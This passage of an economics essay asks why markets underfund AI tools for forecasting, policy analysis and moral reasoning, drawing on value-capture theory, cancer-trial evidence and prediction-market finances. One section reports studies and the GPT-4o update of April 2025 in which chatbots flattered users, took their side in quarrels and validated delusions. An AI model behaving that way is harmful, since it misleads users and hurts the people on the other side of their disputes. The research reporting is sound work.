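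Arrow also noticed that a buyer cannot know what a piece of information is worth until she has it, and by then she has no need to pay. She might therefore offer the average value of similar information in the past. If one forecast in ten saves a city $10 million and the other nine save nothing, she would pay up to $1 million for each. A firm whose forecasts were all of the valuable kind but cost $3 million each to make would lose money unless it could prove that they were better than average.

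This difficulty is greater for sellers of forecasts than for sellers of forecasting software. A ministry can test the software on past questions whose answers it knows, then pay for each new question, so the seller can demonstrate the product without giving away tomorrow's forecast. A maker of epistemic applications may therefore have a higher capture share than Arrow's argument suggests. But the ministry will pay no more than the answers are worth to it. If it publishes them, the maker earns nothing from any benefit to towns, charities and foreign governments.

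The capture share is probably lowest when a tool helps to avert a catastrophe. Suppose a country of 10 million people, about one in 800 of the world's population, buys an early-warning system and uses it to stop an outbreak before it spreads. If the pandemic would have harmed everyone equally, the country's citizens receive about $1 of every $800 of benefit, and a government that cared only about them would pay no more than that. A country near the source would gain more than its share of population implies, but most of the benefit would still go to foreigners. Foreign governments could contribute by treaty, but they face the same temptation as the towns, and there is no world government to tax them.

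Some of the people who benefit from better public judgement have not been born, so sellers cannot charge them. A government can make them contribute to some extent by borrowing money that later taxpayers will repay, but they have no vote on how the money is spent. It is also hard to charge for preventing a disaster, because nobody can be sure that it would otherwise have happened. Insurers sometimes pay for prevention, since a client who avoids a fire saves them a payout. But human extinction would leave nobody to make a claim, so insurers have no such reason to pay to prevent it.

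Forethought hopes that AI for philosophy could help humanity avoid "subtle but catastrophic moral errors", but the victims of such errors are often not the people who would buy a moral-reasoning tool. If a buyer uses the tool and concludes that she owes more to famine victims abroad, they benefit, while she pays for both the tool and the larger donation. She may still want it, because people do care about acting well, but what she will pay depends on how much she cares rather than how much the victims gain.

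### When foresight pays too well

People can also capture more value from information than it creates for society. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) examined perfectly working markets in which people know what others will offer in trade but not what they themselves will own or be able to produce. He found that someone who learns the future early can make a large profit without making society any richer.

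Suppose a trader learns one day before everyone else that frost has ruined part of the wheat crop. She buys 1,000 tonnes at $200 a tonne and sells them the next day at $300. The previous owners would have made that $100,000 if they had waited, and her trade produces no extra wheat. If three equally skilled firms compete to get the news first, each has a one-in-three chance of winning $100,000, so each could reasonably spend $30,000. Together they would spend $90,000 competing for a transfer. In the model, V is zero and revenue is $100,000, so the firms invest even though society loses the full $90,000.

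Hirshleifer then asked how much a community should pay an outsider to tell everyone at once which future will occur. His answer was "NONE", according to *social value of homo economicus* (2009), a blog post that reproduces the passage and objects that this defies common sense and experience. Hirshleifer's answer applies to a community that can only trade what it already has. Early news can even do harm there, because a farmer cannot insure against a frost that everyone knows is coming. The objection is fair if people can do something useful with the news. If farmers hear early enough to plant a hardier crop, the news increases the harvest and is worth paying for.

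The public value of a forecast depends on whether it changes what people do or only who profits. Traders will pay to get a forecast an hour early even if this is useless to the public, while a warning that would help thousands of farmers may have no buyer. Many forecasts have some of both effects. When a trader buys wheat because of a forecast, she pushes up the price, and a miller who sees it rise may save flour. Prediction markets depend on trading for profit to inform other people through prices in this way. But much of the spending on forecasting may go towards getting information before other traders, so total spending shows little about the supply of forecasts for public decisions.

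Hirshleifer also challenged the idea that inventors must receive too little for their inventions. Someone who knows about an invention before the public can bet on its effects. His example was Eli Whitney, who invented the cotton gin in the 1790s and could in principle have speculated on the price of cotton or of land suited to growing it. Likewise, a firm with an excellent flood forecast could buy land that the barrier will protect. The profit might pay for the forecast, but the firm would have to keep the forecast secret until it had bought the land, and the government needs the forecast before choosing where to build.

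Forethought describes another way a strategic application could be both profitable and harmful. Some coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power at everyone else's expense, and a tool for making binding commitments could help someone extort others by making a threat credible. The clique or the extortionist might pay well for such tools, so firms could build too many of them and neglect other strategic applications.

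### Why spillovers must differ

All innovation has spillovers, so showing that a forecasting tool has them is not enough. When an innovation cuts costs, either prices fall and customers gain, or prices stay up and the innovator makes extra profit. In a 2004 paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the economist William Nordhaus derived equations for how these gains are divided and applied them to data on US business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He concluded that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total gains.

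This result arises because innovators at first keep about 7% of the savings, and their extra profit then shrinks by about 20% a year as competitors catch up, while the savings last. At a discount rate of 9% a year, which roughly reproduces his result, a permanent saving of $1 a year is worth about $11 today. A profit that starts at 7 cents a year and shrinks by about 20% a year is worth about 24 cents.

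Nordhaus's figure is not directly comparable with the 50% and 5% in the model because he counted only profit above the ordinary return on investment. The capture share includes all revenue, most of which a firm may spend on staff and computing. His estimate is also an average, so it shows that innovators in general keep very little, but not whether makers of forecasting tools keep less than makers of coding agents.

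If all firms captured the same share of the value they create, they would invest too little in everything but would still choose the right projects first. Suppose that share is 5%. A project that creates $30 of value for each dollar of cost returns $1.50 to the firm, and one that creates $25 returns $1.25, so the firm prefers the project that is better for society. A general research subsidy would correct the shortfall. The case for specifically supporting AI tools for forecasting, deliberation and moral reasoning requires that their makers capture a smaller share than makers of other AI products.

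Daron Acemoglu's 2023 paper *Distorted Innovation* sets out the general theory. In his model, firms direct research towards technologies with high markups and ignore benefits and harms to third parties. If markups or these third-party effects differ between technologies, the market can persistently favour the wrong ones. For example, an engineer who makes a coal plant more efficient can sell the savings to its owner, but a solar panel maker cannot charge the plant's neighbours for cleaner air. Acemoglu combined estimates of how strongly research responds to incentives with rough figures for markups and third-party effects, and found that the distortion could be substantial in energy, health care and industrial automation. He called this evidence suggestive, and it does not cover epistemic tools.

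There is better evidence that expected revenue changes what firms study. *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines* cites the economist Amy Finkelstein's estimate that each permanent $1 increase in expected yearly revenue from vaccines against a disease leads companies to spend 6 cents more a year on research into them. According to the article, which criticises plans to stimulate research with purchase commitments, she found that only large firms responded, and that they did so by testing vaccines they already had. More revenue for public forecasting might likewise lead firms to repackage existing models first. *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs*, a study of cancer drugs, suggests that high returns may have drawn a disproportionate share of research to cancer. There were 4,006 randomised trials of cancer drugs in 2017, about half of all pharmaceutical trials. But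 cancer is also a leading cause of death, so that share alone does not show that high returns drew too much research.

How much of an AI tool's value the seller captures probably depends more on who uses the output than on whether the tool writes code or makes forecasts. A bank that buys a forecast of interest rates keeps most of the benefit and can pay accordingly. A volunteer who uses a coding agent to repair free software creates value for thousands of people who pay nothing. Competition between Anthropic and OpenAI also lowers the price of coding agents, which leaves more of their value with customers.

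### Evidence from cancer trials

A direct test would compare the research firms did with the research society needed, but this is usually impossible because nobody records the projects firms never started. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) got around this problem in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research* by studying cancer medicine. They could list the groups of patients who might benefit from a new drug, count the trials for each group, and predict roughly how long a trial would take.

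The prediction rests on how long patients survive, because a company usually has to show US regulators that its drug helps them live longer. It must therefore wait longer for results from patients who would survive for many years anyway. A private company paid for a trial in patients whose prostate cancer had spread. The trial followed them for a median of 12.8 months and took three years in all. The US National Cancer Institute paid for a trial in patients whose prostate cancer had not spread, which followed them for 9.1 years and took 18 years in all.

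Budish and colleagues argue that a long trial reduces a company's incentive to develop a drug by more than it reduces the drug's value to society. US patents last 20 years, and drug companies normally file for them before trials begin. Leaving aside extensions, a three-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales, while an 18-year trial leaves two. Suppose a drug would be useful for 40 years after its invention, and the company collects 20% of the drug's value while the patent lasts and nothing afterwards. Budish and colleagues cite estimates that drug companies capture 2% to 20% of the value of their innovations. The longer trial cuts the drug's useful life on the market by 41%, from 37 years to 22, but cuts the protected years by 88%. Ignoring discounting, the company's share of the drug's value falls from about 9% to 2%. If managers are also more impatient than society, the share falls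 further.

Budish and colleagues matched a US registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival records, and divided the patients into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer. Patients whose cancer had spread widely had a five-year survival rate of about 10% and were eligible for nearly 12,000 trials, while patients with localised cancer had a survival rate of about 70% and were eligible for just over 6,000. About 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer, compared with more than 17,000 for recurrent cancers. Across the 201 groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials, or about 11% fewer after adjusting for the number of patients.

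This pattern might arise simply because early cancers are harder to study or because patients want the drugs less. Blood cancers can be used to test these explanations, because regulators often accept blood counts and similar measures in place of survival, so trials can be short even when patients live long. Among blood cancers, groups with better survival did not have fewer trials, and blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. Where survival was short, so that using blood counts saved little time, the two kinds of cancer had similar numbers of trials, which makes it less likely that blood cancers are simply easier to study.

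Even a funder with no interest in profit prefers quick results, so Budish and colleagues also compared public with private trials. When the survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6% fewer publicly financed trials, and the number of private trials fell by roughly a further 4.4%. Essentially all of the approximately 120 trials with a known sponsor that lasted more than 20 years were public. The registry named no sponsor for about half of all trials, which would bias the comparison if companies were especially likely to leave out long ones.

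All six technologies that US regulators had approved for preventing cancer relied either on publicly financed trials or on a substitute for survival as the measured outcome. Budish and colleagues estimate, using what they call a back-of-the-envelope method, that US cancer patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the long delays. At $100,000 a year, those years are worth $89 billion.

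Data from a 2018 study of trials in the least developed countries, *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, contradict Budish and colleagues' finding that companies avoid cancers with long survival. Companies there mainly sponsored trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and patients with three of these often live for many years. But these are also among the most common cancers, so companies may have chosen them for the size of the market, which Budish and colleagues adjusted for.

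### How far the comparison holds

The cancer study shows that firms can neglect a class of useful research because it takes too long. Its evidence is about delay, whereas the main argument about public forecasts is about benefits to people who do not pay. Budish and colleagues include such benefits in their theory but do not test that part of it. They give the example of a trial testing whether a pattern of exercise prevents heart disease, which no company would pay for because anyone could follow the advice for free. A published flood forecast is more like that trial than like a cancer drug, because people can use the forecast without paying for it.

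Even the evidence on delay does not apply directly to AI tools. Drug companies must show that a drug works before selling it, but a company can sell a forecasting tool at once and leave customers to find out whether it works. Patents also matter less for a tool that its maker will replace within a year or two. Budish and colleagues could not tell how much of the neglect of slow cancer trials was due to patents and how much to impatient managers. The study has little bearing on AI companies if patents were the main cause, but if impatience was, companies may well avoid work on ten-year forecasts, which take as long to check as one of those trials.

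The result for blood cancers suggests that a disease attracts more trials when regulators accept a quick measure that predicts survival. However, the count combines public and private trials, so it does not isolate the response of companies. Developers of forecasting tools could look for a similar measure, such as accuracy on three-month questions, if that predicts accuracy on ten-year ones. But a poor measure can attract research without producing any benefit. Levels of the protein PSA, for example, rise with the extent of prostate cancer, but the protein does not drive the disease, so a drug that lowers PSA may not lengthen patients' lives. To validate a short-term measure of forecasting skill, somebody would have to track forecasts for ten years at least once, and would probably have to publish the results, which competitors could then use.

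## Why buyers often do not pay for accuracy

The maker of a tool can capture no more of its value than buyers are willing to pay. In the flood example, the planning agency at least wanted a correct forecast and could use it. Other potential buyers gain almost nothing from a correct answer, cannot tell it from a wrong one, or would rather not hear it.

### Voters who gain little from being right

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that a sensible citizen may choose to know little about politics, which economists call rational ignorance. Studying the candidates takes time, and it benefits a voter only if her vote decides the election. Suppose the better of two candidates would leave each of 10 million citizens $1,000 better off, and a voter who would otherwise choose wrongly has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. Knowing which candidate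 is better is then worth a tenth of a cent to her. Even if a policy-analysis tool were free, the time she spent using it would be worth more than that. The same voter may spend an evening comparing cars, because her choice determines which car she gets.

The voter's knowledge is worth far more to everyone else than to her, since a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 billion gain is worth $10,000. If she values a stranger's dollar even 1% as much as her own, the tool is worth about $100 to her, and she might buy it. Rational ignorance therefore explains weak demand better among selfish voters than among conscientious ones. Many other people follow politics for entertainment or conversation, and for those purposes it matters more that the news is interesting than that it is accurate.

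Bryan Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) adds that people enjoy some beliefs more than others. A man may like to think that foreigners cause his country's economic troubles. If a comfortable error led him to overpay for a house, he would lose his own money, but voting on his belief about foreigners does him almost no harm, so he indulges it. Caplan calls this rational irrationality, and he expects the same man to reconsider if someone offers him a bet.

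Downs's voter would use a cheap and accurate tool if it took no effort, but Caplan's voter would stop using it once it contradicted him, even if it were free. Subsidizing a fact-checker would therefore help with ignorance but do little about beliefs that people hold because they enjoy them.

### Advice that buyers cannot judge

Some buyers have a great deal at stake but cannot tell whether they got what they paid for. Michael Darby and Edi Karni called the products they buy credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). A shopper can judge a shirt before buying it and a tin of soup after eating it, but a patient whose appendix has been removed feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased. He has to take the surgeon's word that it was, and the surgeon earns more by operating. Unlike Arrow's buyer, who could value information once she had it, the buyer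 of a credence good cannot judge its value even after the purchase.

Much policy advice is hard to judge even afterwards, and moral advice is harder still. If a council builds a recommended flood barrier and then has ten dry years, it doesn't learn whether the recommendation was sound. A record of past advice helps only if it is long. If one adviser is right 70% of the time and another 60%, it takes about 180 decisions with each before the gap between them reaches twice its standard error, but a mayor may make only a dozen large decisions in a term.

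Buyers who cannot judge a tool's accuracy choose by what they can see, such as confidence, polish and a famous name. Sellers win customers by improving these, while spending on accuracy raises their costs and may win them no customers. Reputation limits the problem when customers return often and share their experiences, as car owners do with garages. Independent tests can also help. If someone publishes how well competing AI forecasters did on the same thousand questions, a ministry no longer has to assess each forecaster itself. But the test covers only certain kinds of question, which may be very different from the decision the ministry faces.

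### Forecasts that contradict managers

Companies can check many forecasts, since they soon learn whether a product launched on time. But the person who decides whether to buy a forecast may be worse off if they do. Suppose a forecast would give a manager's project a 70% chance of failing. Cancelling the project would save her company $10 million, but she would lose the promotion she expects for finishing it. Although the company's owners would gladly pay for the forecast, the manager controls the budget and would rather not buy it.

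In a 2026 argument over whether philanthropists had wasted their forecasting grants, the founder of Inkling Markets and Cultivate Labs said he had faced this problem for 20 years. His companies run internal prediction markets, in which employees trade contracts that pay out if, say, a product launches on time, so the price can be read as a probability. They have worked with more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks. He said clients left because too few employees took part or because senior leaders did not use the forecasts, and that none cancelled because of inadequate software or inaccurate predictions. Low participation is partly a result of leaders ignoring the forecasts, since employees have little reason to make forecasts that nobody acts on.

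He says he has watched leaders ignore strikingly accurate forecasts of product demand, budget overruns and competitors' behavior. Acting on them would have required someone to admit a mistake or give up some authority to a process that did not make the people in charge look good. Leaders welcomed forecasts that supported what they already wanted to do.

This is one vendor's account, and it reflects well on his products. A departing client may give a polite reason rather than tell a supplier his forecasts were useless. The founder's team has also moved towards including forecasts in broader analysis, a product that makes more sense if leaders ignore bare probabilities. In addition, more than 150 organisations were interested enough to start.

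Independent research supports part of his account. Cowgill and Zitzewitz's *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015) examined internal markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous company, which their 2013 working paper of the same title had identified as Koch Industries. The markets showed some biases but still did better than other forecasting methods, according to a summary in Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015). Yet the companies discontinued them, as the economist Robin Hanson pointed out in a comment relayed by Information Transfer Economics (2015). Good forecasts were evidently not enough to keep the markets open, though this alone does not show that managers felt threatened.

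The history of Google's prediction markets suggests that buyers may also not pay for accuracy when the forecasts don't answer their questions. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes a company meeting at which the organisers of an early market, Prophit, announced its first winners beside Google's co-founder Larry Page, so at least one very senior leader was willing to be seen with it. The creator of a later market, Gleangen, struggled for almost three years to get official staff for it, and blames himself for not learning what managers needed. He writes in the same article that traders in his market predicted whether Google would add AI language models to Gmail by spring 2023, while executives wanted to know whether Microsoft would add them to Outlook.

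On this account, executives would have valued forecasts that answered the right questions. But their preference also fits the vendor's explanation, because a forecast about Microsoft contradicts nobody at Google. The small size of internal markets may have mattered too. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* notes that Google, Microsoft, the CIA and British intelligence analysts all ran only small trials, and that markets become more accurate with more traders. A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing contract renewal rates after forecasts that supported clients' leaders with rates after forecasts that contradicted them, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

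### What chatbot users prefer

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister has a stake in the answer and can freely choose which chatbot to use. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports that people in an international survey who described what they wanted from AI mentioned truthfulness more than any other value. In experiments, however, people often prefer sycophantic models.

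Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that took one of these two positions. Across the experiments, participants rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats, people who had talked to the approving chatbot said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also rated their own conduct as 25% more right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants often described the approving chatbot as "objective" or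 "fair".

The other chatbot always disapproved, so people may have disliked being scolded more than they liked being flattered. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) also tested a neutral chatbot. In that study, 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that agreed, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenger more often said it gave the most objective advice.

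In another of the group's experiments, with 391 people, the agreeable chatbot scored well above the neutral one for emotional support and for making people feel valued. The two chatbots' scores for practical advice and new perspectives were not detectably different. Many of these users seem to have wanted sympathy more than information, which is reasonable but gives a company little reason to improve its advice.

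A 2026 experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart suggests that ordinary chatbots already cater to people's preference for validation. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) reports that 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated them, one that challenged them, or a popular one with its usual settings. They enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again, but they felt they had learned more from the challenging one and wrote longer replies to it. The popular chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one.

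Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, between March and August 2025, according to the 2025 preprint of their *Science* paper. Those models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Naveed and Fain tested a newer but small model, GPT-5.4-mini, under different written instructions. They asked it factual questions and then had a simulated user keep pushing a different answer. Under this pressure, the model was right 81.9% of the time when instructed to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when instructed to agree strongly with the user.

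Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with these versions or a mildly flattering one, and had 198 others use them to get feedback on emails they had written. Users rated the accuracy-first version significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they rated the flattering versions no higher than the ordinary model, and their final emails were about equally good whichever version they used. The studies had only about 50 people per version, so they could have missed small differences, and a company's best models may behave differently. On this evidence, a company would gain nothing by making its model more flattering than it already is, but would lose users' approval by making it more accurate under pressure.

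The accuracy-first version differed from the others only in its instructions, so cost was not the obstacle. Lee describes a simulation at Georgia Tech in which an instruction not to simply agree cut the number of replies that endorsed delusions by 73.8%. When accuracy is this cheap to supply, weak demand explains its absence better than a shortage of research money does. Still, no participants in these experiments were asked to pay for a chatbot, and those who said they would come back did not have to do so.

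### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has better evidence of what users do, because it can compare versions of ChatGPT on real customers. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update because the small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day. It believes that a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem.

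The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that one version of ChatGPT won OpenAI's tests because people returned to it more often, although the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was sycophantic. The article summarises a New York Times investigation. OpenAI later gave a newer model a warmer tone because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness.

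The withdrawal also shows that customers and critics can punish flattery, as the update lasted only a few days before the backlash. But people were objecting to flattery they could see. Users in Naveed and Fain's study were content with the ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini, which agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough, because in a three-week study of 1,364 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, those who discussed personal problems with an agreeable chatbot kept finding the conversations more helpful than those who used a neutral one. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy had no easy fix and that fully addressing it would require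 bigger changes to how companies develop and train their models.

### Buyers who do pay, and the errors they leave

Many customers pay for accuracy because errors cost them money. A trader who misjudges an interest rate can lose money the same day, and an insurer that underestimates flood risk has to pay the claims. Lawyers also risk their reputations. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. These buyers bear much of the harm from a mistake and usually find out about it, so AI companies have good commercial reasons to serve them well.

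The same pressure is weaker for errors that customers do not notice or that they enjoy, and for errors that harm somebody else. The last column of this table is a judgement based on those incentives, not a measurement.

| Error | Who bears the cost | When the customer finds out | Commercial pressure to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented court decision | The lawyer who cites it | Usually within weeks | Strong |
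| Underestimated flood risk in an insurance policy | The insurer | After a bad season | Strong |
| Overconfident forecast of a policy's effects | Mostly the public | Years later, if ever | Weak |
| Explanation that does not match how the model reached its answer | Whoever relies on it | Rarely | Weak |
| Taking the user's side in a quarrel | The other person, and later perhaps the user | Rarely | Often in the wrong direction |

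Several qualities that Coefficient Giving wanted researchers to measure correspond to the weaker rows. One is calibration, which is whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A user who hears "almost certainly" and gets a correct answer cannot know that "probably" would have been more honest. Another is whether a model can explain its own output. If it recommends a carbon tax and cites the effect on jobs, a researcher can change the jobs figure and ask again. If the recommendation stays the same, that figure may not have been the real reason. An ordinary customer has little reason to run this check. Coefficient Giving also wanted to know whether models can predict which questions will make them biased or inconsistent, so that they can warn users.

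Even buyers who insist on accuracy may want it only for themselves. A law firm preparing for trial will pay to learn the strongest argument against its client, because the other side may use it. But the firm has good reason to leave that argument out of its own brief, and it would not pay for a tool that explained the argument to the jury.

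## Forecasting and strategic analysis: what the market funds and what it leaves out

Traders, like the law firm, want accuracy for themselves and pay well for it. Investors have already put billions of dollars into forecasting, which makes it the hardest case for the claim that commercial incentives underfund epistemic tools.

### Kalshi and Polymarket

Most of that money went to Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges that run prediction markets for the public. AI forecasters trade on them, though neither exchange is itself an AI tool. The exchanges' accounts show which predictions people will pay for.

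Brave New Coin reports that Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, invested $2 billion in Polymarket in 2025 at a $9 billion valuation. *Trump Jr's fund 1789 Capital leads a $1bn round* (Dina, 2026) reports a further round that values Polymarket at $21 billion.

Kalshi raised $300 million in 2025 and has since raised $1 billion three times. The first two of these rounds valued it at $11 billion and then, in May 2026, at $22 billion (Quartz, 2026). The third, in October, valued it at $40 billion (*Kalshi Raised $1 Billion at a $40 Billion Valuation*, 2026). By November it was discussing another round at $65 billion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Paypers (*Kalshi seeks USD 65 bln valuation in new round*, 2026). An unnamed person told Bloomberg that Kalshi's run rate had passed $5 billion. The research firm Sacra estimates in *Kalshi at $3.5B/year*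 that Kalshi's revenue for all of 2025 was $735 million.

Monthly trading on Kalshi rose from $40 billion in August 2026 to almost $100 billion in October. These notional figures count each contract at its full payout, even if it cost five cents. The breakdown by subject comes partly from Kalshi's own announcement, as reported in PYMNTS's *Kalshi Becomes $40 Billion Company With New Funding Round* (2026).

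| Subject of trading on Kalshi | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | About 80% of volume, mid-2026 | Estimate; Sacra |
| Crypto | $140 billion a year, about 14% | Company-stated, October 2026; PYMNTS |
| Politics, including elections | Over $8 billion a year, about 0.8% | Company-stated, October 2026; PYMNTS |
| Public policy | Not reported separately | |

The percentages for crypto and politics are shares of the $1 trillion in annualized volume that Kalshi claims for its whole business, including commodities and other financial contracts. Kalshi announced the politics figure five days before the US midterm elections, when interest in politics was probably high. Sacra estimates that politics made up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading around the 2024 presidential election. Kalshi's total volume has grown enormously since then, so the fall in share does not mean that people trade less on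 politics.

Kalshi earns about half a cent per dollar traded. At that rate, politics would bring in about $40 million a year, even though it is only 0.8% of the exchange's business. Fees differ between products, so the true figure could be well above or below that. The estimate is still large for this field, at several times the $8–10 million that Coefficient Giving once offered for AI forecasting and reasoning tools. But the money is what traders pay to use the exchange, and only some of them do any research before they bet.

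Most political contracts are also about whether something will happen. An importer who fears a tariff can buy a contract that pays out if the tariff passes, and a trader who follows Congress closely can profit by selling it to her at the right price. Their trade produces a public estimate of the tariff's chances. A finance ministry deciding whether to propose the tariff needs to know how it would affect prices and jobs, but neither the importer nor the trader has paid to find that out.

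Kalshi plans to spend its new capital on stock-market products, indices and contracts on the price of computing power. Its recent investors include a hedge fund and a high-speed trading firm. CNBC reported that institutions accounted for 25% of its volume, excluding market makers (firms that continuously offer to buy and sell).

### AI forecasting companies and their customers

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that four of the companies that build AI forecasters have raised more than $15 million between them, less than a two-hundredth of what Kalshi raised in its last four funding rounds. The best-known companies in the field are FutureSearch, Preseen and the British company Mantic. They mostly take general models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and add software that directs the research. A typical system searches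 the news, sends several models to investigate different parts of a question, has them debate the answer and combines their estimates. Mantic also buys paywalled data, and Preseen is trying to score pundits on their past predictions to decide which ones to read.

In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky says hedge funds are the quickest buyers because they can move fast if they think a forecast will make them money. Mantic's customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions. Mantic also supplies a large American company with scenarios of how its industry's regulation might develop, and it has worked for the British government. FutureSearch's co-founder, Dan Schwarz, sees possible customers in medical research, where a forecast could help a funder choose which treatments to back.

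Some of the companies and their founders trade for themselves. FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi gained 6% between June and September. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that he said he couldn't multiply his money by as much again, because his AI had already taken the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Trading can therefore fund a good forecaster, but only up to the amount other traders are willing to lose.

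The companies compete with people who have long sold foresight privately. Hedge funds such as Bridgewater try to hire superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Banks and consultants sell strategic advice, and OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for investment banks is aimed at some of the same work. Consultants' total revenue would greatly overstate spending on foresight, since they also sell implementation and extra staff, and some clients hire them to endorse decisions already made.

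Financial firms are the first to buy forecasting tools because a fund, like the bank with its interest-rate forecast, keeps most of the benefit. If a forecast adds a tenth of a percentage point to the expected return on $100 million of bonds, it is worth $100,000 to the fund, as long as rivals don't have it too. A company that gets early warning of a new rule can likewise redesign its product before its competitors do.

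These forecasts are now cheap enough that poorer customers could afford them. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for an estimate of whether Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, has released a tool called Autocast that accepts almost any question. *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes a livestream on which Hanania and Metaculus's director of product asked Autocast about a war between the United States and China, and about whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100.

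Small budgets may also be enough to build such tools. Jeffrey Liang, working alone, spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data to build a forecaster that beat all four funded start-ups in a major tournament. Public-interest prizes for this work are modest. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) offers $175,000 a year to people who build forecasting bots, which is less than Kalshi takes in every 20 minutes at its reported run rate. Yet 173 bots entered the spring tournament, and hobbyists built seven of the top ten. The difference in budgets is therefore weak evidence about whether more money would produce better forecasters.

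### How accurate AI forecasters are

Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports on the spring 2026 tournament, in which both teams answered 99 questions about the following months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots answered within an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots by their results on other questions, so that a bot could not make the team through luck on these 99. It then combined each team's answers into one forecast.

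The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome, with zero meaning a tie. If the professionals gave 60% to an event that happened, the bots would score about −20 if they gave it 49%, and about −1 if they gave it slightly over 59%.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | Did the professionals lead by more than luck would explain? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
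| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The latest result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The gap between the teams had a p-value of 0.935, so a gap at least that large would be very common if they were equally good. The p-value also implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could really be ahead by as much as 6 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, compared with nine in spring.

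Results from ForecastBench support the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute, which receives philanthropic grants, runs this test and has used only yes-or-no questions, about half generated automatically from economic and other data and half taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025 the best model was still clearly behind superforecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081, and the trend suggested that AI would catch up around November 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably reached parity. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

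On 5 September, Liang's bot became the first AI to win the Metaculus Cup, and AI systems also took second and fifth place. The Cup lasts about four months and has roughly fifty questions. Entrants earn more points the closer their forecasts are to the right answer and the longer they stay close. In July, Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%.

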